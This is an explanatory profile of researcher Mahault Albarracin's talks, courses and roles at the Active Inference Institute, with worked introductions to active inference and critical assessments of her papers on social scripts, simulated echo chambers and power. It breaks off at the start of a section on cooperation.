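# Mahault Albarracin at the Active Inference Institute: livestreams, symposia and the arguments made there

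## What are active inference and the Active Inference Institute?

Mahault Albarracin is a cognitive computing researcher who trained in Montréal, works at the AI company VERSES, and models social life with active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as prediction. Albarracin usually publishes with co-authors, so it is hard to tell Albarracin's views from the group's. The Active Inference Institute is a volunteer-run non-profit that streams talks and paper discussions. Its recordings help distinguish Albarracin's views because Albarracin speaks in them directly.

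### Active inference

In active inference, an agent perceives, learns and acts to keep its observations close to what its model predicts and prefers. The theory's best-known proponent is the neuroscientist Karl Friston of University College London. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Hermann von Helmholtz, who in the nineteenth century described perception as unconscious inference, in which the brain guesses at the causes of its sensations. Around 2000, neuroscientists revived this idea as predictive coding, and then as the hypothesis that the brain weighs prior expectations against new evidence by the rules of probability. In the mid-2000s, active inference added the claim that action serves the same objective as perception, since an agent can close the gap between prediction and observation either by revising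 its beliefs or by acting to change the world.

Suppose a traveller in a railway station does not know whether the train will leave from platform 1 or platform 2. The right platform is a hidden state. The traveller's *generative model* is an internal model of how hidden states produce observations. Here it consists of a prior belief that the two platforms are equally likely, and a rule about evidence, which is that a stranger with the same ticket walks to the correct platform 80% of the time.

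*Surprise* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to an observation. The stranger walks to platform 1, which the model gave a probability of 0.5, so the surprise is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. An observation with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprise of about 4.6. Surprise in this technical sense doesn't require any feeling.

To compute surprise exactly, an agent must add up every hidden state that could have produced the observation. With two platforms that is easy; with an ordinary street scene it is hopeless. The agent therefore works with *variational free energy*, a computable upper bound on surprise:

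$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}[\ln Q(s) - \ln P(o,s)]$$

Here $Q(s)$ is the agent's current belief about the hidden state $s$, and $P(o,s)$ is the model's probability for that state and the observation $o$ together. In this theory, perception is the revision of $Q(s)$ to reduce $F$. If the traveller ignores the stranger and stays at even odds, $F$ is 0.92. If the traveller moves to 80% for platform 1, as Bayes' rule requires, $F$ falls to its minimum of 0.69, which equals the surprise.

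Variational free energy scores beliefs about what the agent has already observed. To choose between plans, the agent needs a score for observations still to come, and that score is *expected free energy*:

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}[\ln \tilde{P}(o)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q(s \mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s \mid \pi)]\big]$$

The expected free energy of a plan $\pi$ is minus its expected fit to the agent's preferences, minus the information the agent expects to gain from it. $\tilde{P}(o)$ is the probability that the agent's preferences attach to an observation, and the second term measures how much the observation would change the agent's belief. The agent favours the plan with the lowest expected free energy. Da Costa and colleagues write expected free energy as risk (the distance between what the agent predicts and what it prefers) plus ambiguity (how unclear the observations would be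 even if the agent knew the hidden state). The two versions are equal when the preferences concern observations directly, as they do here.

Unusually, active inference expresses preferences as probabilities. For example, a traveller who wants to eat has a model in which being fed is likely. There is no separate reward, although Da Costa and colleagues note that one can read the log probabilities as rewards.

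The traveller is hungry and doesn't know which platform to use, but has no preference between platforms. There is time either to buy a sandwich or to read an accurate departure board. Buying the sandwich would leave the traveller unsure of the platform, while reading the board would leave the traveller hungry.

| Preference, fed : hungry | Belief about the platform | Score for sandwich | Score for board | Choice |
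|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 : 20 | 50 : 50 | 0.22 | 0.92 | sandwich |
| 60 : 40 | 50 : 50 | 0.51 | 0.22 | board |
| 60 : 40 | 80 : 20 | 0.51 | 0.42 | board |
| 60 : 40 | 90 : 10 | 0.51 | 0.59 | sandwich |

In the second row, the sandwich scores −ln 0.6 (0.51). The board scores −ln 0.4 (0.92) for the hunger, minus ln 2 (0.69) for resolving a 50/50 uncertainty about the platform, which gives 0.22 when rounded only at the end. A hungrier traveller (first row) eats instead. So does one who is already fairly sure of the platform (last row), because they would learn little from the board. The traveller's curiosity fades as the uncertainty does, without a separate rule in the formula for when to explore.

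*Precision* is the confidence an agent gives to a belief or a source of evidence, and it determines how far that source shifts the agent's beliefs. In the example, it is the 80% that the traveller's model assigns to strangers. At 60%, one stranger's walk would move the traveller from even odds to only 60:40. At 90%, it would move the traveller to 90:10, the last row of the table, and the traveller would no longer check the board. High precision on other people's behaviour therefore also lowers the value of checking for oneself.

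Another term that comes up constantly is *Markov blanket*, the set of states that separates a system from its surroundings and through which the two affect each other. Da Costa and colleagues divide it into sensory states, which the inside of the system does not directly influence, and active states, which the outside does not directly influence. They add that modellers usually draw this boundary around the brain, so an agent's own arm counts as part of the outside world.

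The Active Inference Institute (2024) applies the framework to everything from elementary particles to planetary ecosystems. A description that fits every system cannot by itself distinguish one system from another. Da Costa and colleagues start from the claim that a system's most likely behaviour maximises the evidence for a model of its world, which they call a tautology. Behaviour then depends entirely on the generative model, and they treat choosing the right kind of model as an open problem. Support for a paper that applies active inference to people or to AI must therefore come from the particular model it builds, not from its use of the framework.

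### When agents watch one another

The stranger, whom the traveller has so far treated as a signpost, is also an agent with a model and a view of the station, and may be watching the traveller. Each agent's actions become evidence for the others, so what each observes depends on what the others have come to believe, and the world it faces is no longer fixed.

Suppose the first stranger walks to platform 1 on a hunch that is right 80% of the time, and two more people follow. A fourth person who treats the three walks as independent, each 80% reliable, will be more than 98% sure of platform 1. Yet only the first walk carried any information about the train, so the crowd is wrong one time in five. Everyone reasons correctly from their own model, but the model leaves out who was watching whom. An agent that included this would need beliefs about other agents' beliefs, and the calculation would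 grow quickly.

### Two senses of alignment

Writers on active inference use "alignment" in two senses. It can mean agreement between agents, whose beliefs or goals have come to match. It can also have its usual meaning in AI safety, where an AI system is aligned if it acts as people intend or value. A crowd waiting on the wrong train platform is aligned in the first sense because its members share a belief about where the train will arrive. A station app that tells everyone to move to platform 2 contradicts that belief, but it is aligned in the second sense because it does what its users want.

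Da Costa and colleagues propose that an AI system could learn a person's generative model. Since that model includes the person's preferences, the system would learn what the person wants and could then act to fulfil it. To illustrate, they sketch Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics in mathematical form, as rules for an agent that acts cautiously to minimise the ill-being of others. Learning someone's preferences isn't enough to make a system serve them, since a swindler also needs an accurate model of what the victim wants. The commitment to serve those preferences has to come from the way someone designs or trains the system. Da Costa and colleagues include that commitment in their proposal, which they present as a conceptual roadmap for later numerical studies.

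### The Institute and its recordings

The Institute began as a handful of people who met in 2020 under the name Team Comm. According to its own history, they streamed their first session, on narrative as active inference, on 28 July 2020, and started work as the Active Inference Lab in 2021. In mid-2022 the lab became the Active Inference Institute, a non-profit registered in Delaware, and in 2024 it gained federal tax-exempt status as a 501(c)(3) organisation. Volunteers do all the work. Small private donations up to November 2024 totalled less than $5,000, and a 2023 application to the US National Science Foundation failed.

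Aguirre, Boik and colleagues (2023), in *The Active Inference Institute and Active Inference Ecosystem*, wrote as members of the Institute that its output compares favourably with that of some well-funded think tanks. They also hoped that people would one day use the term "active inference" as widely as "machine learning". The Institute is therefore a friendly host, and a speaker there probably meets more learners and colleagues than opponents. This makes the sessions better evidence of what speakers think than of how well their ideas withstand criticism.

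The Institute has always offered free access to its activities, and by November 2024 it had released more than 500 videos. Its Livestreams series discusses one paper at a time and had covered 58 papers. Researchers had presented their own work in more than 90 GuestStreams, and ModelStreams cover code and simulations. Darius Parvizi-Wayne has hosted an interview podcast, Active Inference Insights. In 2023 the Institute ran two full courses. Chris Fields lectured in a six-week course on physics as information processing, and Albarracin was one of five organisers of a twelve-week course on active inference for the social sciences. Reading groups work through textbooks chapter by chapter, and the Active Inference Institute's *June 2026 Newsletter* (2026) lists one that meets weekly on Sanjeev Namjoshi's *Fundamentals of Active Inference*.

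Albarracin has sat on the Institute's Scientific Advisory Board, which had 33 members at the start of 2026 (Active Inference Institute, *January 2026 Newsletter*, 2026). Members provide reviews and informal advice, a commitment of at most a few hours a month (Active Inference Institute, *November 2025 Newsletter*, 2025). In 2026, Albarracin received a Research Fellowship (Active Inference Institute, *March 2026 Newsletter*, 2026), an unpaid post for research of the fellow's choosing. Neither role makes Albarracin a spokesperson for the Institute or makes the Institute responsible for Albarracin's arguments.

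The Active Inference Institute discusses a paper over several sessions that share a number. Session ".0" gives background and context. In *ActInf Livestream #036 ~ "Modelling ourselves"* (2022), for instance, the Institute's Daniel Friedman and Bleu Knight opened the series on 10 February 2022 by introducing a paper by Matt Sims and Giovanni Pezzulo on mental representation. Sessions ".1" and ".2" are group conversations, which authors may join. The Institute billed the ".1" session in the series that includes *Active Inference LiveStream 057.2 ~ Active Data Selection and Information Seeking* as the first participatory group discussion of the paper. For paper 58, *From pixels to planning*, the Institute promised in its *Institute updates* (2024) that the authors would join both group sessions.

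The numbering matters when quoting from a series, because a ".0" session gives the presenters' reading of the paper, which its authors may never have endorsed. The Institute also publishes transcripts, which are generated by automatic speech-to-text and then edited by volunteers. The video is more reliable for exact wording.

### The Symposium

The Institute holds the Applied Active Inference Symposium online once a year. The first took place on 21 June 2021, when the Institute was still a lab, and had one featured guest, Karl Friston. The edited transcript, *Prof. Karl Friston, Applied Active Inference Symposium, June 21, 2021* (Friston, Douglass and colleagues, 2021), has three parts named after the lab's three units, Education, Communication and Tools. The second symposium, on 31 July 2022, was about robotics and had two four-hour sessions that began twelve hours apart. Its programme also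 included Ben White on artificial empathy and collective intelligence (Active Inference Institute, *2nd Applied Active Inference Symposium*, 2022).

The third Symposium, on 22 August 2023, came closest to Albarracin's subject. Its title was "Enacting Ecosystems of Shared Intelligence", according to the Active Inference Institute's *July 2023 Newsletter* (2023). In 2024 the event moved to November and grew to three days, the 13th to the 15th. It focused on bioregional modelling, which models regions defined by ecological rather than political borders. Kiefer, Tolchinsky and colleagues (2024), including Albarracin, contributed to its abstract book.

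The Active Inference Institute's *September 2025 Newsletter* (2025) announced "Industry" as the theme of the fifth Symposium, on 12–14 November 2025, with Friston as keynote speaker. The mailing-list notice *5th Applied Active Inference Symposium* (2025) listed livestreams, pre-recorded videos and interactive sessions. Afterwards the Institute counted more than 45 presenters and more than 30 hours of sessions. Some sessions were on games, embodiment and philosophy, so a year's theme is a loose guide to what a speaker talked about. The Institute scheduled the sixth Symposium for 12 and 13 November 2026, again online and free, and named no theme in its June call for presenters.

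## What has Albarracin presented at the Institute, and in what roles?

The Institute first discussed Albarracin's work in the tenth series of its livestreams. Albarracin then took part in a course, a Symposium and a podcast interview. The last appearance on record was at the fourth Symposium, in November 2024.

| Date | Format | Paper or subject | Others involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between July 2020 and February 2022 | Livestreams 10.1 and 10.2 | "A Variational Approach to Scripts" | Not listed |
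| 2023 | Twelve-week course | Active inference for the social sciences | Four other organisers |
| 22 August 2023 | Third Symposium | No title in the announcements | 18 other announced speakers |
| 7 December 2023 | Podcast interview | Epistemic communities, social scripts and AI | Darius Parvizi-Wayne (host) |
| 13 November 2024 | Fourth Symposium, conversation | Power and "active ignorance" | Sonia de Jager |
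| 13–15 November 2024 | Fourth Symposium, talk | "Sustainability Under Active Inference" | Not listed |

### Livestreams, course and podcast

"A Variational Approach to Scripts" (2021), by Albarracin and colleagues, is about scripts, the shared expectations about how a type of social event unfolds and who does what in it. The Institute held two group discussions of the paper and later posted excerpts on its podcast feed as *Variational Approach to Scripts- 10.1.2* (31 May 2022) and *Variational approach to scripts- 10.2.1* (8 July 2022).

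The discussions are older. The Institute streamed its first session in July 2020 and had reached series 36 by February 2022. If the series were evenly spaced, series 10 would have taken place around December 2020, and the group would have been reading a draft. The Institute did not name the speakers when it posted the excerpts, so a remark from series 10 can be attributed to Albarracin only if the recording shows Albarracin making it.

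The 2023 course offered students lectures, as well as office hours with the lecturer and teaching assistants. It is better evidence of Albarracin's commitment to the Institute than of Albarracin's views. Organisers choose the topics and speakers, but the arguments a lecturer makes in class are the lecturer's own.

For the third Symposium, the Active Inference Institute (2023) announced a final line-up of 19 people, including Albarracin, Karl Friston and the psychiatrist Anna Lembke. The announcements gave no title for Albarracin's part. The Institute streamed the event in two blocks, starting at 02:00 and 14:30 UTC. Speakers interpreted the day's theme, shared intelligence, loosely. Inês Hipólito discussed the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life and the planet regulate each other, and Nynke Boiten discussed how artificial agents can reason about one another's thoughts.

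The podcast is the easiest of these sources to use because it is an interview with a single guest. *Epistemic Communities, Social Scripts, AI* (2023) was the second episode of Active Inference Insights. Its title lists three of Albarracin's interests: scripts, AI, and epistemic communities, which are groups held together by beliefs that their members keep confirming for one another.

### The fourth Symposium

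Albarracin had two slots at the fourth Symposium. One was a conversation with Sonia de Jager, a researcher at Erasmus University Rotterdam, who listed it as an invited talk at the "Active Inference 2024 Symposium" on 13 November 2024. That was the Institute's event, since its Symposium opened that day and the 2024 abstract book by Kiefer and colleagues lists both Albarracin and de Jager as contributors.

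In *Active ignorance*, de Jager (2024) described a plan to discuss two papers together. Albarracin would present a paper on power, which ties a person's power partly to their capacity to take in and process information. De Jager would respond with "active ignorance", a proposal to update the picture of the mind that active inference takes from Immanuel Kant, in which the mind structures its own experience. De Jager also planned to discuss the "negintelligible", a term for the ways a mind can work against itself, particularly when its information is incomplete or a problem is too hard to compute.

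The two subjects are in tension. If power grows with the capacity to process information, a mind that works against itself should lose power, yet powerful people often benefit from not finding things out, as when a manager avoids asking how a subordinate met a target. De Jager's abstract is written in the future tense, so it describes only what the two speakers intended to discuss. Readers would need the recording to learn whether they discussed this tension.

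Albarracin's other slot was a talk called "Sustainability Under Active Inference". It matches a paper on the links between sustainability, resilience and well-being that Albarracin and colleagues had published in *Systems* that May. The talk shows which parts of the group's argument Albarracin chose to present to this audience.

### Where the record stops

Albarracin does not seem to have spoken at the fifth Symposium, in November 2025. That year's abstract book (Safron, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) covers live and pre-recorded talks and names 39 contributors, including de Jager but not Albarracin. However, the Active Inference Institute counted more than 45 presenters, so some are missing from the book, and Albarracin could have joined a panel without submitting an abstract.

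There is no evidence on whether Albarracin has a role in the sixth Symposium, in November 2026. The Active Inference Institute had not yet named any speakers when it called for presenters in June. No GuestStream by Albarracin has been found, which is a little surprising because researchers use that format to present their own work, but there are so many recordings that a search could easily miss one.

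### Adviser, co-author and fellow

Albarracin joined the Scientific Advisory Board in 2024, when it had 34 members, up from 15 in 2023. Its members are outside experts whose work includes reviewing grant proposals and advising on scientific integrity. Some also volunteer as mentors to the Institute's interns. Candidates can apply online, and the Institute selects a new group at the end of each year.

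The Active Inference Institute (2024) describes the board as advisory and "not a managing board". A separate board of directors, with six members in 2024, sets strategy and meets every quarter. Three officers handled administration: Daniel Friedman as president and treasurer, Alexander Vyatkin as vice president and Bleu Knight as secretary. The Institute also had five legal members, including Friston. Albarracin was not a director, officer or legal member, and was not one of the two officers who signed the June 2026 newsletter.

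Albarracin also co-authored the Institute's 2024 survey of itself and its field with 29 others, but not the 2023 paper it expands. They worked on the survey in a shared online document from September to November 2024 and finished a version in time for the fourth Symposium. The author list doesn't show who wrote which part, so the survey's claim that all systems are agents, for example, isn't evidence that Albarracin holds that view. The Institute kept a full record of the edits, which could show who wrote what.

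The Research Fellowship that Albarracin received in 2026 is more selective than an advisory role. The Institute had five Research Fellows and 34 advisers in November 2024, and it describes fellows as people who have contributed substantially through publications and presentations. The default term is two years, which would take Albarracin's fellowship into 2028. Fellows get access to the Institute's computing resources and network, but no say in how the Institute is run.

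### The International Workshop on Active Inference

Albarracin had a more senior role at a different event, the 2025 International Workshop on Active Inference (IWAI), where she and David Benrimoh, a physician and researcher at McGill University, were general chairs. The workshop has taken place every year since 2020, first online and then in Grenoble, Ghent and Oxford. The 2025 meeting, at McGill in Montréal from 15 to 17 October, was the first in North America.

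None of the Institute's 2024 officers sat on the nine-person committee listed in the IWAI (2025) programme, but the Montréal workshop and the Institute's Symposium share speakers. Friedman, the Institute's president, co-authored a talk on meditation at the workshop. Friston gave the closing keynote there and another keynote at the Symposium four weeks later.

The workshop is small for an AI conference, but it is growing. VERSES's *Reflections on International Workshop on Active Inference 2025* (2025) reports that attendance rose from 120 to 176 in a year, the number of papers from 54 to 76, and the number of authors from 145 to 200. In a field this small, one person can easily chair a conference, advise an educational charity and work for a leading company at the same time.

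Albarracin also co-authored four contributions to the 2025 programme. They include "On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds", with David Hyland, and a poster with the mathematician Dalton Sakthivadivel on resilience in systems that maintain themselves. Nicolás Hinrichs, the lead author of a third contribution, then took part in the Institute's fifth Symposium, though Albarracin may not have. Albarracin's connection with the workshop goes back at least to the Grenoble meeting, whose programme includes a paper by Alex Kiefer and Albarracin on speeding up an agent's search through possible plans by grouping similar ones together (IWAI, 2022).

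### The tie to VERSES

In December 2023 Albarracin was Director of Product at VERSES and a doctoral candidate in cognitive computing at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM). Albarracin was still working on the doctorate in April 2024, when giving a lecture at Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e). The biography in TU/e's *HumAIn Dialogues lecture Mahault Albarracin* (2024) lists Albarracin's interests as active inference, gender fluidity, scripts, and affordances (the possibilities for action that an environment offers). By October 2025 Albarracin had a PhD and was Director of Research Strategy and Product Integration at VERSES.

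VERSES sold Genius, a platform for building AI systems with active inference, so it had a commercial interest in the theory's success. It used the Montréal workshop to promote both the theory and the product. Three of the nine people on the organising committee worked for VERSES. The company also sponsored the panel on social science and a conversation between Friston and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of generative AI. A VERSES researcher moderated the conversation.

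In the company's account of the workshop, Albarracin said that people from other disciplines would one day use active inference without knowing how it works: "They'll just need to understand that it works." This fits poorly with the Institute's main purpose, which is to teach people how active inference works. But the remark comes from company publicity, where an executive has good reason to promise an easy product, so it would be unfair to read it as Albarracin's considered view of education.

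Albarracin's affiliation also varies between documents. The Institute's 2024 survey, which Albarracin co-wrote, lists only UQAM beside Albarracin's name, while the workshop's 2025 programme lists only VERSES. Both were accurate, but a reader of the survey alone would not learn that Albarracin worked for a company that sold the method.

In their welcome to the workshop, Albarracin and Benrimoh wrote that generative AI was running into fundamental limitations and that active inference would become more relevant as a result. Generative AI has kept improving since then. VERSES, the company that had invested most visibly in active inference, announced on 10 February 2026 that both of its founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, had resigned for personal reasons (VERSES, 2026), and on 18 June that it was discontinuing its AI operations and looking for strategic alternatives (VERSES, 2026). VERSES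 is Albarracin's last known employer but may not be the current one.

### How central is Albarracin?

Albarracin contributes regularly to the Institute and is one of several people who connect it with academic research and VERSES. Friston was VERSES's chief scientist, sat on all three of the Institute's advisory boards from 2022 to 2024 and is a legal member of the Institute. Tim Verbelen, another VERSES researcher, was on the advisory board two years before Albarracin.

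Others also brought the company's ideas to the Symposium. Denise Holt (2024) reports in *Exploring the Spatial Web Protocol* that Friston opened the 2024 event with a keynote. She then gave a talk on combining active inference with the Spatial Web, a proposed way of connecting AI agents and devices that VERSES was also promoting. The Institute would have had close ties to the company even without Albarracin's participation.

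Most of Albarracin's own sessions are about how people come to share habits, beliefs and power, an unusual subject in a field where much of the work concerns brains, robots or mathematics. By the end of 2023 the Institute had run only one full course on social science, which Albarracin helped to organise.

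## How does Albarracin explain shared habits and echo chambers?

In Albarracin's papers, people come to share habits and beliefs because relying on one another saves effort. Someone who knows how a restaurant visit goes doesn't have to work out each step, and someone who trusts like-minded friends doesn't have to check every claim. This reliance can also leave a group stuck with a belief that nobody tests.

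### Scripts in the head and in the culture

In *A Variational Approach to Scripts* (2021), the subject of the Institute's tenth livestream series, Albarracin, Constant and colleagues try to reconcile two meanings of "script". Psychologists and early AI researchers used the word for a person's mental outline of how an event goes. Many sociologists use it for the cultural practices, rules and ways of speaking that make up an institution. It is unclear how scripts come to shape buildings and customs if they exist only in people's heads, or how a person knows what to do next if scripts exist only in the culture.

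Researchers also disagree about how much a script specifies. A "strong" script fixes the order of events, as in an American restaurant, where the host seats the guests before they order. A "weak" script covers only what is typical of a situation, such as keeping quiet in a library.

The group argues that an ordinary generative model can represent all of these meanings. Active inference researchers label its main parts A to D. A restaurant visit shows these parts more simply than flirting, the paper's main example, though the paper mentions restaurants only to illustrate the order of events.

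| Part | What it contains | In a restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| A | How likely each observation is in a given situation | The person at the door with menus is probably the host |
| B | How one situation leads to the next | Guests sit, order, eat and then pay |
| C | Which observations the agent prefers | A meal arrives and nobody stares |
| D | What the agent expects at the outset | The visit begins with a wait at the door |

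The weak script consists of A, C and D. The strong script consists of B and the preferences in C that give the sequence its goal.

The model has two levels. At the lower level, the diner infers the current stage of the visit from what is visible. At the upper level, the diner infers a role, in this case that of a guest. The role shapes what the diner expects at each stage, and each stage that goes as expected is further evidence for the role.

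The other half of the script is in the restaurant itself. A "please wait to be seated" sign is a *deontic cue*, a signal in the environment that directly prompts the appropriate action, so the diner stops at the door without weighing the alternatives. This also shows the next arrivals what people do there. The diner's internal script and the one built into the restaurant therefore reinforce each other.

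Now suppose the diner visits a European pub, where customers typically pay before they eat. The diner sits down and waits, but nobody comes. The diner can revise B for pubs, or look for an action that leads to being served, such as going to the bar to ask.

Following a script also lowers free energy. Part of free energy increases with how much a person's beliefs change, and a diner with the right expectations has few beliefs to change. Albarracin and Pitliya (2022), in *The nature of beliefs and believing*, add an example of how a pattern can form in the environment without anyone planning it. People who cross a park wear down the grass, and later walkers follow the worn line and deepen it.

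According to the scripts paper's statement of contributions, Albarracin was responsible for the script theory and its formulation in active inference, while Friston checked the mathematics. The paper contains no simulation or data. Albarracin and colleagues call it the first of several steps, although they write that the model can predict precisely which behaviours a population will adopt in an epidemic. The model can't do that yet. If guests paid before sitting down, a modeller would write a different B, so the model fits any sequence of events equally well.

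A better test would be what happens when someone breaks a script. The group expects that others will sometimes punish the offender and sometimes embrace the change, but says little about when to expect each. Without that, the paper offers a useful vocabulary for comparing theories of scripts, but not yet a theory that could be proved wrong.

### A simulated social network

Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues (2022) built a simulation in *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference*. Its agents discuss two incompatible claims, Idea 1 and Idea 2, on a simplified version of Twitter, and they observe only one another's posts. Each agent assumes that one of the Ideas is correct, although neither is.

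Each agent has beliefs about which Idea is true and about what each of its neighbours thinks. It also tracks what it is posting and whom it is reading. It cannot observe its neighbours' views directly, so it infers them from their posts.

At every step, an agent updates its beliefs and then does two things:

- It posts one of two hashtags. An agent that is 70% sure of Idea 1 posts the hashtag for Idea 1 with a probability of 70%.
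- It chooses one neighbour to read next. The agents have no preferences about what they see, so they choose the neighbour from whom they expect to learn most. In some runs, habit also affects the choice.

The group argues that even an agent that always looks for information can end up in an echo chamber, because it estimates how much it will learn using its own model, which may be wrong. In what they call *epistemic confirmation bias*, the agent assumes that people who hold the correct view also post more reliably. Since it thinks its own view is correct, it expects to learn more from people who share that view.

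The bias enters the model as a precision, γ. By default, an agent assumes that a post matches its author's belief 73% of the time. If the author's belief is also true, the assumed probability is instead

$$\frac{e^{0.73\gamma}}{e^{0.73\gamma}+e^{0.27\gamma}}$$

This comes to 80% when γ is 3, the lowest value in the main experiments, and 98% when γ is 9, the highest.

### Why the belief is hard to reverse

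Albarracin and colleagues describe the bias as extra weight on information from like-minded peers. Suppose a reader is 80% sure of Idea 1, which is odds of 4 to 1. The reader treats posts that support Idea 1 as 80% reliable and posts that oppose it as 60% reliable. By Bayes' rule, each supporting post multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so two of them raise the odds to 64 to 1. Each opposing post divides the odds by only 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so it takes eleven of them to bring the reader from 64 to 1 to below even odds. A reader who treated both kinds of post as 80% reliable would be back at even odds after three.

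The simulated agents are fairer than this. Suppose γ is 9 and an agent already knows what its neighbours think. When a believer in Idea 1 posts in its favour, the agent's odds on Idea 1 rise by a factor of 0.984/0.73, or about 1.35. When a believer in Idea 2 posts in favour of it, those odds fall by the same factor. The agent gives equal weight to posts from allies and opponents once it reads them, but it is less inclined to read its opponents. If it is 90% sure of Idea 1, it expects 0.040 units of information from an ally's next post and 0.023 from an opponent's, in the same units as the traveller's scores.

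Showing opposing posts as a remedy for echo chambers should change some minds if people resemble the simulated agents, but it would do much less if they resemble the reader in the first example.

### What the simulations found

The networks had between 12 and 30 agents. The paper's conclusion gives 30 as the main size, but the three main experiments used 15, and illustrative runs used 30. Each experiment varied two parameters over 15 values each, with 100 runs of 100 steps for each of the 225 combinations.

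| Parameter | Meaning | Range | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ | Strength of the confirmation bias | 3 to 9 | Raised it, including in dense networks |
| p | Chance that any two agents are connected | 0.2 to 0.8 | Lowered it, and had more influence than γ |
| ω | How stable agents think their neighbours' views are | 0.05 to 1.0 | Lowered it when γ was below 6.64; no clear effect above that |
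| η | How quickly reading someone becomes a habit | 0 to 0.9 | Raised it, most of all when γ was high |

The group measured polarisation as the gap between the highest and lowest belief in Idea 1 at the end of a run. A gap near 1 means at least two agents are sure of opposite things. The gap can be the same for an even split as for a single dissenter among 15 agents, so it is a poor guide to whether a network has divided into opposing groups.

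An agent has about three neighbours on average at the lowest setting of p and about eleven at the highest. Sparse networks polarised at every level of bias because clusters with little contact settled on an Idea independently. Denser networks usually reached consensus, but with a strong bias, most runs could end in polarisation even when p was 0.8.

As the group had predicted, habit made agents more likely to return to a neighbour they had read before, whatever they expected to learn. Surprisingly, a stronger bias made them slightly less likely to return to the same neighbour. Albarracin and colleagues suggest that raising γ makes every neighbour with unknown views more interesting, including those who turn out to disagree.

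The result for ω is harder to interpret. The group had predicted that agents who think their neighbours are fickle would keep checking on everyone, which would prevent polarisation. In the experiment, these agents polarised more than the others when the bias was weak, and about as much when it was strong. The group still writes in the paper's discussion that a belief in fickle neighbours counteracted polarisation, as predicted, but the reported results do not support this.

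The range of ω may also have been too narrow. By the paper's formula, an agent at the top of the range gives a neighbour a 73% chance of keeping its current view at the next step, and an agent at the bottom gives it 51%. Every agent in the experiment therefore considered its neighbours rather fickle, so the prediction about stubborn neighbours remains largely untested.

### Is the bias needed?

The group cites studies that found echo chambers on Twitter and Facebook, and shows that its model can produce a similar pattern. It did not fit the model to any data. Many models can produce such a pattern, so the resemblance is weak evidence for this one.

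They compare their model with simpler models of opinion only in words. In a "bounded confidence" model, agents ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. The group objects that this restriction is hard-coded, and that agents in older models can often see one another's opinions directly. The objection about seeing opinions is a good one, since real people have to guess what others think. The objection about hard-coding is less convincing, because the group also built its own bias in by hand. A direct comparison would run both models on the same networks and check which better predicts whom real users read.

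Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch (2018) raise a more serious problem in *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers*. Their simulated agents applied Bayes' rule without error and still formed echo chambers. Madsen and colleagues conclude that biases might worsen echo chambers but are not necessary for them to form. The 2022 results are partly consistent with this, since sparse networks polarised even when γ was low. They also found that larger networks encouraged echo chambers, so results from 15 agents may not carry over to a platform with millions of users.

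Madsen and colleagues then broadcast truthful information to the whole network, which reduced the echo chambers but did not eliminate them. The 2022 model has no such broadcast because neither Idea is true. It can show how a group becomes certain, but not whether a group with a false belief would correct it after receiving accurate information. Albarracin and colleagues suggest adding a truthful signal in future work.

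The model also leaves out a motive that the group discusses, which is that people may avoid opponents because disagreement is unpleasant. The paper's introduction cites research on that discomfort, but the simulated agents choose allies only because they expect to learn from them. The two motives need different remedies, because evidence that allies are unreliable should change the behaviour of someone looking for information but might not affect someone looking for comfort.

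### Power

Some people have far more influence over a group's beliefs than others. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues, 2025) attributes this both to whom people associate with and to how much information they can process. A company director, for example, can delegate reading and analysis to staff, consider more possible plans, and attract more attention and help as a result, which further increases the director's influence. Scripts matter here because they direct attention. The paper's example is the slogan "There is no alternative", which replaces a complicated choice with a simple story that takes little effort to follow. People under immediate pressure are more likely to depend on such stories, while people with secure resources can plan further ahead. The paper proposes measuring power as the amount of information that an agent's actions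 carry about what happens next. This would make the idea testable in principle, but it would also count people as powerful if they reliably broke things by accident.

### The Markov blanket objection

Some critics reject the theory behind all of these papers. Active inference rests on the free energy principle. *As One and Many*, a paper on group-level models, defines this principle as the claim that one can describe any system with a stable boundary as minimising variational free energy. This boundary is called a Markov blanket.

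Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Markov Blanket Trick* that the free energy principle merely extends Bayesian inference to every subject through the Markov blanket, the "trick" of the title. They also argue that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them.

Maxwell Ramstead, a co-author of both the scripts paper and the echo-chamber paper, replied in *One person's modus ponens* (2022). In Ramstead's reconstruction, the critics' main argument is that the principle applies only to systems with a Markov blanket, so it does not apply to the systems in question, which lack one. Ramstead accepts the logic but disputes that the blankets are missing. Newer work measures how close a system comes to having a strict blanket, with a score of zero meaning that it has one. This answers the objection that blankets are too rare, but not the objection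 that describing something in terms of a blanket explains little about it.

Albarracin and Riddhi Pitliya, a colleague at VERSES, published their own reply, *Situated models and the modeler*. The title suggests a defence based on the modeller's point of view. That would fit their paper on belief, where they say that a person can have a Markov blanket or be part of a larger system with its own, depending on the perspective. But a boundary chosen for convenience can't show that a group really is an agent. Raja, Baggs and colleagues (2023) answered the commentaries in *Trick or treat*.

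The first objection barely weakens the echo-chamber simulation. The programmers specified exactly what each agent observes and does, so the results do not depend on whether real people or groups have Markov blankets. The objection is a bigger problem for Albarracin and Pitliya's claim that a community can itself be a higher-order agent that gathers evidence for a shared model.

The second objection applies to both the simulation and the scripts model. The simulated agents read every hashtag without error and know from the start that there are exactly two Ideas to choose between. The diner in the restaurant must already know how to recognise a host. Albarracin and colleagues leave it to future work to explain more fully how people learn such categories.

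## What does Albarracin argue about cooperation and aligning AI?

In the echo-chamber simulation, agents come to agree by reading one another's posts, but they never act together. In later papers on joint action, Albarracin argues that agents coordinate when they expect the same things to happen next, and that they cooperate when each gives enough weight to what the other gets. Only the claim about cooperation is supported by simulations.

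### Shared expectations

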